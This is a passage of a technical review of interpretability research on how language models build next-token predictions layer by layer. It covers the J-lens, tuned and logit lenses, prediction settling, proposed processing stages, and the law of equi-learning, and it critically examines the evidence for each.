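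The toy model shows how the J-lens differs from a tuned lens. If later layers add (−1, 2) to every state, a small change to the middle state passes through unchanged, so $J_l$ is the identity. The J-lens therefore doesn't correct for this constant and ranks A first, as the logit lens does. If later layers instead add twice the first number to the second, $J_l$ includes that step, so the J-lens applies it early, as the tuned lens does, despite using derivatives.

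What derivatives can exclude is mere correlation. Suppose that one entry of the state is high whenever the text is a recipe, and that recipes often continue with "salt", but that the later layers don't use this entry to predict "salt". A lens trained to match the output could still learn the association. A Jacobian wouldn't include it, because changing the entry wouldn't affect the output. (Belrose and colleagues found no direction of this kind at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, so it isn't clear how often the problem arises.)

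Because it averages over later positions, the J-lens also gives high ranks to words that the hidden state tends to make the model more likely to output later in the text, not just as the next token. For example, the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, but the J-lens shows it at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden state's components along the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

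They repeated this swap on 50 questions that each needed one unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed to the one implied by the new fact in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the J-lens's ranking in that order, before the answer, 49. A lens that returned only the predicted answer at every layer would not show these intermediate results.

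Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens recovered the concepts best on every set, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two sets and a substantial lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall. On two-step questions, erasing the J-lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction, measured by KL divergence.

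The comparison's design favors the J-lens because, on two of the six sets, the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break, where predicting the next token reveals little about the hidden concept. When they measured how closely each lens matched the model's next-token distribution, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence from the output than even the logit lens through most of the layers. The J-lens is better suited to finding intermediate concepts than to tracking how the next-token prediction improves.

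It can also show only single tokens, so "blackmail" appears as "black". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. They asked Claude to write passages that lead naturally to each word, averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear, and constructed a direction for the word from the difference between its average and those of other words. This lens can show "blackmail" directly. But like the tuned lens, it is fitted to predict upcoming words, and it sometimes already shows the answer in early layers.

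No one knows why J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or an average Jacobian may be a poor approximation across so many remaining layers. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and left open whether smaller ones have the same structure.

### Tests outside Anthropic

A self-described beginner later built a version of the J-lens for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), but it failed to beat the logit lens. The main measure was the median rank each lens gave the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and roughly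 tied at the other.

The code passed two basic checks. Setting $J_l$ to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the calculated derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network. Increasing the sample from 30 sequences to 150 made almost no difference. Excluding the first positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's early ranks by up to a factor of 20, but it still lost the comparison at every layer.

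Most of this agrees with the original paper, which also found the J-lens worst at matching the next token. The GPT-2 test didn't measure how well the lenses find intermediate concepts, which is the J-lens's main use. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works best, and both versions are much smaller than the Claude models in the paper. The sample was smaller than the paper's 1,000 sequences, though in Sonnet 4.5 as few as 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

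The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on. This is harder to reconcile with the paper's account, because the J-lens's matrix averages over effects on later positions. In GPT-2 medium, its disadvantage grew from about 5 nats at the first of these places to about 7 at the fifth. This result counts against using the J-lens to forecast text in small models. It doesn't directly test the paper's claim, because a word that a state makes more likely at some point needn't appear within five tokens.

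*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, also reports a test on a newer open-weight model. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, contributed to the commentary. Anthropic, which invited it, says he independently replicated some of the original paper's findings.

The GPT-2 experiment also showed that common tokens can distort a lens's score. Both lenses add the same fixed bias just before their final scores, and this bias favours frequent tokens. Removing it worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer tested from 43 to 910, so much of its apparent success there came from guessing common tokens. In another trial, when only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ were kept, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts,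 it produced only nine different top guesses, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

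## How do predictions change from layer to layer?

Perplexity and KL divergence at each layer are averages over many tokens, so they can improve smoothly even if no single prediction does. Several groups have therefore tracked individual predictions, recording the layer at which the model's final top token moves into first place and which tokens ranked first before it.

### How jumps can produce a smooth average

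Suppose a four-layer model predicts three tokens, A, B and C. Each has a probability of 0.10 until one layer raises it to 0.80, where it stays. The increase happens at layer 2 for A, layer 3 for B and layer 4 for C.

| After layer | Loss on A (bits) | Loss on B (bits) | Loss on C (bits) | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
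| 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The average loss falls by exactly 1 bit per layer. The table in the first section had the same four losses for a single token whose probability doubled at every layer. The averages alone don't show whether every prediction improves steadily or jumps once.

When each token jumps once, the average loss depends only on the share of tokens that haven't jumped yet. If $u_l$ is that share after layer $l$, the average loss here is $0.32 + 3u_l$ bits. If half of the remaining tokens jump at each layer, the average's distance from its final value also halves at each layer. Similarly, the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample falls along a smooth curve, even though each atom decays all at once. So a steady halving of the average's distance from its final value doesn't show that the loss on any single token falls that way.

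*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source toolkit that computes the logit lens's loss on each token after each layer. This is meant to distinguish tokens that the model gets right in early layers from those that need all of its layers.

A sudden fall in this loss can still be misleading, because earlier layers may already represent the right answer in another language. When Razzhigaev and colleagues gave Llama3-8B the German words for one to seven, the middle layers decoded mostly to English tokens, and the correct German tokens appeared gradually in later layers. If the next word is "acht", a state that decodes to "eight" has a high loss, even if it already represents the right number.

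The top guess can change from one layer to the next even when the distribution barely changes. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.25, a tiny change can swap their order.

### Early guesses and common words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lenses released by Belrose and colleagues to track the top prediction across the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They gave the models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and sorted each model's vocabulary by how often tokens occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and tokens outside the top thousand make up 35–40%.

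After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses had changed by the last layer, as had almost all of the first-layer guesses from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that attention has gathered little context in the early layers, and the best guess without context is a common token.

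However, the guess may come from the tuned lens rather than the model, because the constant vector that the lens adds at each layer can produce a default guess by itself. Suppose a hidden state contained no information about the text, and "the" had the highest average probability, at 5%. The lens would then rank "the" first at every position, even if the model eventually predicted it at only a few. Uninformative hidden states are therefore enough to make common tokens dominate the early readings.

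Gupta and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in two ways. First, they found that the lens gave frequent tokens about as much probability at each layer as the final layer did. But a lens that ignored the text could pass this check perfectly, as with the bias measure described earlier. Second, they trained new lenses with the updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early guesses. This is better evidence because it makes it less likely that the lens had learned to favour the token just because it was so frequent in training.

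The checks support the claim that early states contain little information about the next word. They don't show that later layers revise an early prediction, as "refine" suggests. Later layers might build the final prediction from other information in the state, without using the early one.

The same doubt applies to a result about parts of speech. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top around layer 5 of 32 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier tokens need less computation. But a lens that always showed "the" in its early layers would be right immediately whenever the model ended up predicting "the". The researchers found a similar pattern when they recorded the last time each token rose to the top instead of the first, but a default guess could also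 produce this pattern by staying in place until something displaces it.

### The order in which top tokens settle

After the top token stops changing, later layers still alter the rest of the ranking. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* by applying the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles. They say that a rank settles at a given layer if the token at that rank stays the same through all later layers. In their illustration, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44 of 48, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

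They looked at the top five ranks and kept only the positions where the top token had settled by 85% of the way through the layers, so that enough layers remained to study. Their own illustration doesn't qualify, because its top token settles too late, at layer 44. On average, higher ranks settled earlier. Rank and order of settling agreed moderately, but more closely than in any of 1,000 random shuffles of the settling layers.

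The order also appeared in ViT-L/16, a 24-layer image classifier, and in the 32-layer decoder of the speech recogniser Whisper-large, though in Whisper only for the first three ranks. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that a transformer determines the top token, then the second, and so on, as separate tasks with a discrete switch between them. From a GPT2-XL hidden state, a simple classifier predicted with 91% accuracy which of five such tasks the model was performing, compared with 20% by chance.

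Lioubashevski and colleagues also ran the experiment on a GPT2-XL with random, untrained weights. Its top four ranks also settled in order, and the classifier reached 86% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. They take this as a sign that ordered settling is built into the architecture.

A series of decisions is also a less convincing explanation, because an untrained model hasn't learned to make any. A statistical effect might be enough to explain the pattern. Among 50,000 random scores, the gap between first and second place tends to be wider than the gap between fourth and fifth, so small later changes are less likely to alter first place. The token in first place can also only move down, while one in third place can move up or down.

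An intervention by Lioubashevski and colleagues weakly supports the idea of a switch. They took two positions at which the model eventually predicts the same token, but at which that token settles at different layers. They copied the state from the position where the token had already settled into the position where it would have settled later. The token then tended to settle at the layer where they inserted the state. But the copied state already ranked the token first, so this result would be expected whether or not there is a separate signal to move on to the next task.

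### Do harder questions take more layers?

Gupta and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with answers A to D, and from a sentiment test with the answers "positive" and "negative". According to the tuned lens, the valid answers reached the top of the ranking within roughly the first half of the layers, and the later layers determined which of them ranked first. This could happen very late. On the sentiment test, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer of Pythia-6.9B.

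They then ran a sentiment question through Pythia-6.9B, copied the hidden state at the answer position after a given layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The switch occurred close to the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the lens tracks a real change in the model, although it concerns the set of possible answers, not the choice between them.

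When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the model needed more layers to predict the first token than the later ones. In three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, such as "New York City", the first token became the top-ranked prediction around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. A tendency to guess common words can't easily explain this, since "City" isn't a likely guess for text in general. The later tokens may instead need hardly any recall, because "New York" is already in the input when the model predicts "City".

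Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more directly in the family stories described earlier, by changing how many relationships the model had to combine. They tested 100 stories for each number of relationships from two to ten, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In most of the smaller models, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories.

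Researchers traced how information moved between positions. They changed one relationship in a story, for example from "brother" to "uncle", which changed the model's answer. They then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position, and measured how much this shifted the model back toward its original answer. If restoring the state at the changed word has no effect after layer 15, the information needed for the answer must already have been copied to later positions.

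In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. On average, it also reached the final position earlier, which might leave more layers to work out the answer. The evidence for this earlier arrival is weaker, because it didn't recur in a second set of stories with more varied relationships.

The effect of difficulty became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. Accuracy on harder stories then rose in later layers than accuracy on easier ones, especially in the larger models. These models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers fine-tuned only the attention parts, the models kept their language ability and could still handle longer stories, but they solved easy and hard stories at about the same depth. Models can therefore learn to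 use more layers for harder problems, but ordinary language training seems to teach them to do this only to a limited extent.

### Stages and phases

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes dividing the whole stack of layers into four stages. The proposal is based on a million tokens of text and on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

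| Stage | Proposed role | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins the pieces of words and names | Attention stays close to the current position |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about meaning and context | Probes improve, but the logit lens's prediction hardly does |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear and KL divergence falls |
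| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that are no longer useful | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Lad and colleagues identified prediction and suppression neurons by multiplying each MLP neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the neuron's effect on every token's logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and have little effect on the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Prediction neurons began to appear about halfway through the layers and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons were most common in the last few layers.

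The boundaries between stages are based on different measurements. Lad and colleagues identify the first stage mainly by how far back attention reaches and by the severe damage caused by removing the first layer. The third stage starts where prediction neurons appear, and the fourth where suppression neurons overtake them. They call the boundaries fuzzy, and say that stages can overlap and that averaging over tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. If half the tokens changed stage at layer 8 and the other half at layer 16, an averaged curve could suggest a boundary at layer 12, even though no token changes stage there.

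Lombardo and colleagues use one measurement to define three phases. They trained tuned lenses on 226 million tokens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each lens uses a matrix to correct the hidden state. For each layer, they found the directions in the state on which this correction acts most strongly, and calculated how closely those directions line up with the next layer's. A score of 1 means two neighbouring layers have the same set of directions, and 0 means the sets are at right angles.

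This score rose over the early layers, stayed roughly level and then fell. To place the boundaries between these three phases, Lombardo and colleagues smoothed the curve, split it in the middle and looked for the sharpest bend in each half.

| Phase | Average share of the layers | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Puts several candidate tokens into the state |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | Raises one candidate above the others |
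| Focal Convergence | 21% | Writes the winner in a form the unembedding can read |

Most of the extra layers in deeper models went to the middle phase. Each additional layer lengthened it by about 0.9 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in OLMo2. The last phase stayed the same length in Qwen2.5 and grew by only about 0.1 layers in OLMo2. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their additional layers to choose between candidates.

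The method finds two bends, and so three phases, in any curve with this general shape. The boundaries were stable when the researchers kept more or fewer directions, and simple single-peaked curves fitted the scores well. But stable boundaries don't necessarily mark sudden changes in what the model does, and the share of positions where the trained lens's top guess matched the final prediction rose continuously through all three phases. The researchers also didn't change any hidden states to test the proposed roles, so the phase names are interpretations of the geometry.

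### Late arrival at the readout

The last of these phases is the easiest to connect with other evidence. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and studied the five that trained successfully. At 84% of positions, the model's final top token took first place for good in the last four layers, and at 39% of positions it did so only in the last layer.

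He also measured what each part of a layer contributes by decoding its output as the logit lens would, then calculating the angle between the result and the model's final logits. An output at 0 degrees points directly towards the final prediction, and one at 90 degrees contributes nothing in that direction. Attention outputs stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. MLP outputs were near 85 degrees for most of the stack, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

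A prediction could become readable this late because the layers rotate information already in the state until it lines up with the unembedding, or because they add a new vector that the unembedding can read. Oskin looked for the single rotation that best turned the states before this change into the states after it. The best rotation captured only 38% of the change, and the states also became 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can do. When he inserted a real rotation between two layers as a check, the same method captured all of it. So in these models the late layers mostly add the prediction rather than rotate existing content into it.

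Oskin argues that it is useful to keep the earlier layers' work away from the readout, because attention blends information from many positions. If that information took the form of next-token predictions, attention would mix up predictions meant for different places in the text. To test this, he took the vectors that attention blends and rotated them 10 degrees towards the readout. The loss rose 64 times as much as it did after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no blending, the two rotations did almost equal damage. With blending, the ratio fell to 16 at 40 degrees, because a random rotation of that size also harms the model badly.

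The models in these experiments are small, with about 125 million parameters, but the phase measurements suggest that much larger models behave similarly. In all eight models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, MLPs dominated the updates in the last phase. The updates in that phase also grew, by up to ten times.

Reading earlier layers through the unembedding can mislead, as Oskin (2026) shows in *Through the Looking Glass*. He tested whether a component's output predicts how strongly it drives another component higher in the stack. The correlation was −0.02 when he decoded the output through the unembedding, which would suggest no connection, but 0.28 when he measured both components in the receiving layer's own coordinates. He also found that a vector added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction at the readout, while one added in the last third of the stack kept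 up to eight tenths.

### Which disagreements come from the lens?

Findings differ most on how early a prediction starts to form, mostly because of the lens used. Lombardo and colleagues found that the trained lens's top token matched the final prediction at up to about 35% of positions in the first phase and 56% in the second. The logit lens's top token matched at about 1% in the first phase, 3–10% in the second and 30–50% in the third. Both lenses decoded the same states, so the whole gap must come from the difference in decoding.

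That gap affects the four-stage account. The claim that the first half of the layers makes little progress towards a prediction rests on the logit lens, and a trained lens shows progress there. The counts of prediction neurons aren't an independent check, because they also use the final unembedding. A neuron that raises the scores of certain tokens in a middle layer's own coordinates wouldn't be counted.

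A trained lens can show the answer at an early layer even when the answer reaches the model's readout late. If the late layers write the answer as a new vector, a lens that shows it earlier is predicting that addition. For the same reason, the layer at which the top prediction stops changing can't be compared across lenses. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens on GPT2-XL and Lioubashevski and colleagues used the logit lens on the same model, so the settling layers they report aren't equivalent.

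The lens's reading after the last layer is the model's actual output, so the lens matters less at the end of the stack. Lad and colleagues found that the distribution sometimes became more spread out in the last layers of Pythia models, and Curth and colleagues found the same in several other model families on family stories. The final spread is exact, but the size of the change still depends on the lens, which might understate the spread in the layers just below the top.

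Studies disagree about whether models use more depth for harder problems. Earlier studies by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues found no sign that they do, but Curth and colleagues found an effect of story length. Curth and colleagues attribute the difference from Hu's results partly to that study's looser definition of difficulty and its averaging of measurements over many answer tokens. Averaging over a long answer could hide an effect, because most of its tokens may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard. The stories Curth and colleagues used end in a single-token answer. A different choice of lens wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because restoring hidden states showed the effect of story length without decoding middle layers.

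The number of stages a study finds also depends on how it identifies them, not just on the lens. Lad and colleagues combine attention patterns, neuron types and the effects of removing layers, while Lombardo and colleagues look for bends in a single curve. Both average over many tokens, so neither count shows how many stages a single prediction goes through, or whether it moves between them gradually or in one jump.

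## What does the law of equi-learning claim?

The law of equi-learning states that the prediction residual (PR), a measure of next-token prediction, falls by about the same factor at every layer. Each layer has a single PR value, calculated from thousands of positions at once, so PR can't show how any individual prediction forms. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su proposed the law in 2024, after finding a similar pattern in networks that classify images.

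### The law in image classifiers

Images are easier to classify from a layer's vectors if images of the same class lie close together and different classes lie far apart. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured this with a quantity they call separation fuzziness:

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(SS_w \, SS_b^{+})$$

The matrix $SS_w$ measures how much the vectors vary around the mean of their own class, and $SS_b$ measures how much the class means vary around the overall mean. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which is used because $SS_b$ usually has no ordinary inverse. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each vector is a single number, $D$ is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them.

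Suppose a layer places two shirts at 1 and 3 and two shoes at 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, the variance within classes is 1 and the variance between them is 9, so $D$ is 1/9, or about 0.11. If the next layer moves the shirts to 1.5 and 2.5 and the shoes to 7.5 and 8.5, $D$ falls to about 0.028. Multiplying all four positions by ten would leave $D$ unchanged.

He and Su trained networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, using three training methods. In all nine networks, fuzziness after $l$ layers closely followed

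$$D_l \approx \rho^l D_0$$

where $D_0$ is the fuzziness of the raw images and $\rho$ is a decay ratio between 0 and 1. They call this the law of equi-separation. The correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of $D$ was between −0.997 and −1.000. In one of the 20-layer networks, $\rho$ was 0.818, so fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. After 19 layers, about 2% of the original fuzziness would remain.

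The law applies to the training images, and it appears late in training, when the network has nearly finished fitting them. In a 20-layer network, it began to appear after about 100 passes through the data. Before training, fuzziness could increase with depth, and early in training the lower layers improved faster than the upper ones. The law did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over a batch of images.

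Residual networks, which add each block's output to a running sum as transformers do, didn't follow the law layer by layer. The law did hold when He and Su counted each block of two or three layers as one step, though it fit less well in the deeper ResNet18. Whether progress is "equal" therefore depends partly on what counts as a step.

He and Su also argue that equal factors make a network less sensitive to errors in its weights. Suppose two layers together reduce $D$ to a quarter of its original value, and an error adds 0.01 to each layer's factor. If both factors were 0.5, their product becomes 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.260. If they were 0.25 and 1, it becomes 0.26 × 1.01, or 0.263. He and Su assume errors of the same size in every layer, which they acknowledge is improbable. In one comparison of two networks with similar training loss, the one that followed the law had a test accuracy of 23.85%,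 against 19.67% for the other. But they found other networks that performed well on test data without following the law.

### How PR is calculated

In a March 2023 draft of that paper, He and Su reported that the law didn't appear to hold for BERT. They suggested that language models might learn features of individual tokens, rather than whole sentences, at each layer. In their next paper, they score the hidden state at each token position.

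He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, run text through a model and record the hidden state $h$ at each position after a given layer. They pair each state with the token that actually comes next, and represent that token by its index number in the vocabulary. If the next token is number 5,000 in the list, the regression's target is the number 5,000. They then fit a linear regression, $\hat{x} = w \cdot h + b$, and calculate

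$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum (x - \hat{x})^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x$ is the index of the true next token, $\hat{x}$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar{x}$ is the average index. PR is the share of the variance in the index that the regression leaves unexplained. It is 0 if every prediction is exact and 1 if the regression does no better than always guessing the average.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, with values of 1, 2 and 3 at three positions, and the next tokens have indices 100, 200 and 600. The best-fitting line predicts 50, 300 and 550. The squared errors add up to 15,000, and the squared distances of the indices from their average, 300, add up to 140,000. PR is 15,000/140,000, or about 0.11.

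This is an unusual way to score a prediction of the next token. The regression has almost no error if it returns 501 when the true token is 500, even if the two tokens have unrelated meanings. It also has to return one number, so it can't divide its probability between two tokens as a language model can. If a text is equally likely to continue with token 100 or token 900, the regression's best guess is 500, which might be a token that would never fit there. The numbering affects the result, because the law becomes less clear when He and Su shuffle it.

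PR is a linear-probe score, so it avoids one of the logit lens's problems. He and Su fit a new regression at every layer, and its weights can adjust to a rotation of the hidden states, so PR doesn't rise just because the middle layers use different coordinates. But as with any probe, a low PR doesn't show that later layers use the information. PR also doesn't use the model's unembedding or output probabilities.

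He and Su calculate PR on the same text they use to fit the regression, which makes it lower than it would be on new text. For Llama 2, for instance, they used 100 documents of at most 512 tokens each, or up to about 51,000 positions. Each hidden state in the 13-billion-parameter version has 5,120 numbers, and a regression on that many random numbers would explain about a tenth of the variance by chance. This effect alone can't make PR fall from layer to layer, because every layer has the same number of inputs, but it affects comparisons between models of different widths.

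### The law and its evidence

The law of equi-learning has the same form as the earlier law, but starts from the first layer's output:

$$\mathrm{PR}_l \approx \rho^{\,l-1} \, \mathrm{PR}_1$$

He and Su leave out the initial embeddings because these contain no information about the surrounding text. Each layer lowers log PR by the same amount, so log PR falls in a straight line from layer to layer.

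He and Su tested 20 open-weight models released between 2018 and 2024, including the recurrent networks RWKV and Mamba. The largest models have 14 billion parameters, because the study was limited to models that fit on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each. For each model, they measured the correlation between log PR and the layer number.

| Models | Parameters | Text used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
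| GPT-1 | 117 million | BookCorpus | −0.997 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | BookCorpus | −0.994 |
| Llama 1 | 13 billion | peS2o | −0.994 |
| Llama 2 and its chat version | 13 billion | peS2o | −0.988, −0.983 |
| Llama 3 and its instruct version | 8 billion | BookCorpus | −0.993, −0.992 |
| Mistral 7B, six versions | 7 billion | C4 | −0.988 to −0.991 |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | BookCorpus | −0.994 |
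| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | BookCorpus | −0.993 |
| phi-3-medium, two versions | 14 billion | C4 | −0.992 |
| RWKV and its chat version | 14 billion | C4 | −0.991 |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | BookCorpus | −0.997 |

BookCorpus consists of books, C4 of web pages and peS2o of scientific papers. He and Su tried eight text collections and generally used the one that gave the strongest correlation for each model, so the correlations in the table are close to the highest they found. The 20 models also aren't independent tests, because six are versions of Mistral 7B and several others are pairs of a base model and its chat version. The correlations within these pairs are nearly identical, which suggests that fine-tuning for conversation hardly affects the pattern.

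A correlation this strong shows that PR falls steadily, but it is weaker evidence that PR falls by the same factor at every layer. In a 12-layer model, the drop in log PR could grow with each layer until the last drop was three times the first, and the correlation with layer number would still be −0.989, well within the range in the table. Even at −0.997, GPT-1's value, the last drop could be about 1.7 times the first. A better test would compare the factors at individual layers.

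### What the factor means in GPT-1

GPT-1 has 12 layers and a decay ratio of about 0.993. There are 11 steps from the first layer to the last, so the ratio of the last layer's PR to the first's is

$$0.993^{11} \approx 0.926$$

PR at the last layer is about 92.6% of its value at the first layer. At this rate, PR would take about 99 layers to halve, whereas fuzziness in the 20-layer image classifier halved in three and a half, even though the two laws have the same form.

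PR falls so little in GPT-1 that it is hard to tell whether it falls by an equal factor or an equal amount at each step. Halfway through the 11 steps, equal factors would leave 96.2% of the first layer's PR, while equal amounts would leave 96.3%. The GPT-1 results therefore support the claim that progress is even, but provide little evidence that it is geometric.

He and Su also claim that a model has achieved exactly half of its capability in predicting the next token at the middle layer. This follows from the law if capability means the total reduction in log PR after the first layer, because half of the steps then produce half of the reduction, whatever the value of $\rho$. GPT-1's PR itself has also fallen by about half of its total drop at the middle layer, 3.8 of 7.4 percentage points. But if a model's PR fell to a quarter of its starting value, it would reach half of that starting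 value at the middle layer, so two-thirds of the drop would have happened by then.

The definition also leaves out the first layer's contribution, because it measures progress from that layer's output. It doesn't imply that half of a model's final predictions are correct or readable by the middle layer. According to the logit lens, most predictions in Oskin's small models settled late. PR could still have fallen evenly in those models, because the two methods measure different things.

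He and Su take the law as a challenge to the view that some layers do much more of the feature learning than others. They find the pattern surprising because training scores only the last layer's output and doesn't require each layer to make equal progress. Their evidence supports the challenge only for features that help a regression predict an index number.

### When the law appears during training

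He and Su measured PR in copies of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Before training, PR could rise from the lower layers to the higher ones. The law became visible after about 8,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the model had been trained on some 16 billion tokens, less than 6% of the total. The pattern then persisted, and $\rho$ continued to fall until training levelled off.

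The order of events is similar to that in the image classifiers, but the law appears much earlier relative to the length of training. The classifiers had gone through the same images about 100 times when the law began to appear. A language model usually sees its training text only once or a few times, so the law of equi-learning can't depend on fitting the training data almost perfectly.

He and Su tested the effect of repetition on existing GPT-2 models with 2.8 billion parameters. Some had trained for different numbers of passes over the same 4 billion tokens of web text, and the law didn't appear when there were too few passes. Others had all trained on 55 billion tokens in total, but with different amounts of repetition. Ten repeats, for example, would mean only 5.5 billion different tokens. In this second group, the law didn't hold when the text was repeated too often.

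He and Su conclude that the law holds only with enough total training and enough different text. They call this a crucial condition for training effective models, but their experiments show only when the pattern appears, not that following the law makes a model more effective.

### Larger models

He and Su compared at least four sizes each of GPT-2, RWKV-Raven (the chat version of RWKV) and Mamba, and found four trends. Larger models tended to have

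- a lower PR after the first layer
- a lower PR after the last layer
- a higher decay ratio $\rho$, so each layer removed a smaller share of PR
- a lower ratio of last-layer PR to first-layer PR, so the whole stack removed a larger share.

The last two trends are compatible because larger models usually have more layers. For example, a 12-layer model with a $\rho$ of 0.98 would end with 80% of its first-layer PR. A 48-layer model with a $\rho$ of 0.99 would end with 62%, even though each layer would reduce PR by only 1% instead of 2%.

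He and Su suggest that layers in larger models may each be less effective than those in smaller ones. But $\rho$ would also be higher if a deeper model divided similar work into smaller steps. Splitting one layer with a factor of 0.98 into two equal steps would give each step a factor of about 0.99, and the two together would be as effective as the original layer.

The PR at the first layer may be lower in larger models simply because their hidden states are wider. Wider states give the regression more inputs, so it can fit the same text more closely, partly by chance. He and Su mention the increased size of the first-layer states, along with their quality, as a possible reason. The same effect could contribute to the lower PR at the last layer, so neither trend by itself shows that a larger model's states contain more information about the next token.

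Extra depth didn't always help the image classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the 20-layer networks ended with more fuzziness than the 8-layer ones, because $\rho$ rose by more than the extra layers could make up for. Final fuzziness was lowest with 6 layers for handwritten digits, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

### Models trained on other tasks

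BERT and its 2019 variant RoBERTa learned to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides. T5, also from 2019, learned to reconstruct missing stretches of text, using an encoder to read the damaged text and a decoder to write the missing parts. None of the three models followed the law when He and Su calculated PR for the next token.

They then changed the regression's target to match each model's own training task. BERT and RoBERTa now followed the law, but with a lot of noise. He and Su think the noise may come from how these models are trained. Training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction, then replaces most of these with a blank marker, replaces some with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. T5 didn't follow the law even on its own task, perhaps because its decoder relies heavily on information from the encoder.

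BERT and RoBERTa are also post-LN models, unlike nearly all the others in the study. But this can't be the whole reason for the noise, because GPT-1 is post-LN too and has one of the strongest correlations.

He and Su suggest that these results may help explain why next-token prediction has become the standard training task. This argument is weak because a regular decline in PR doesn't measure how well a model performs. The comparison also includes only three models, one of which differs in architecture as well as task. The comparison does show that a deep stack of trained transformer layers isn't enough to produce the law.

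### Earlier and later tokens

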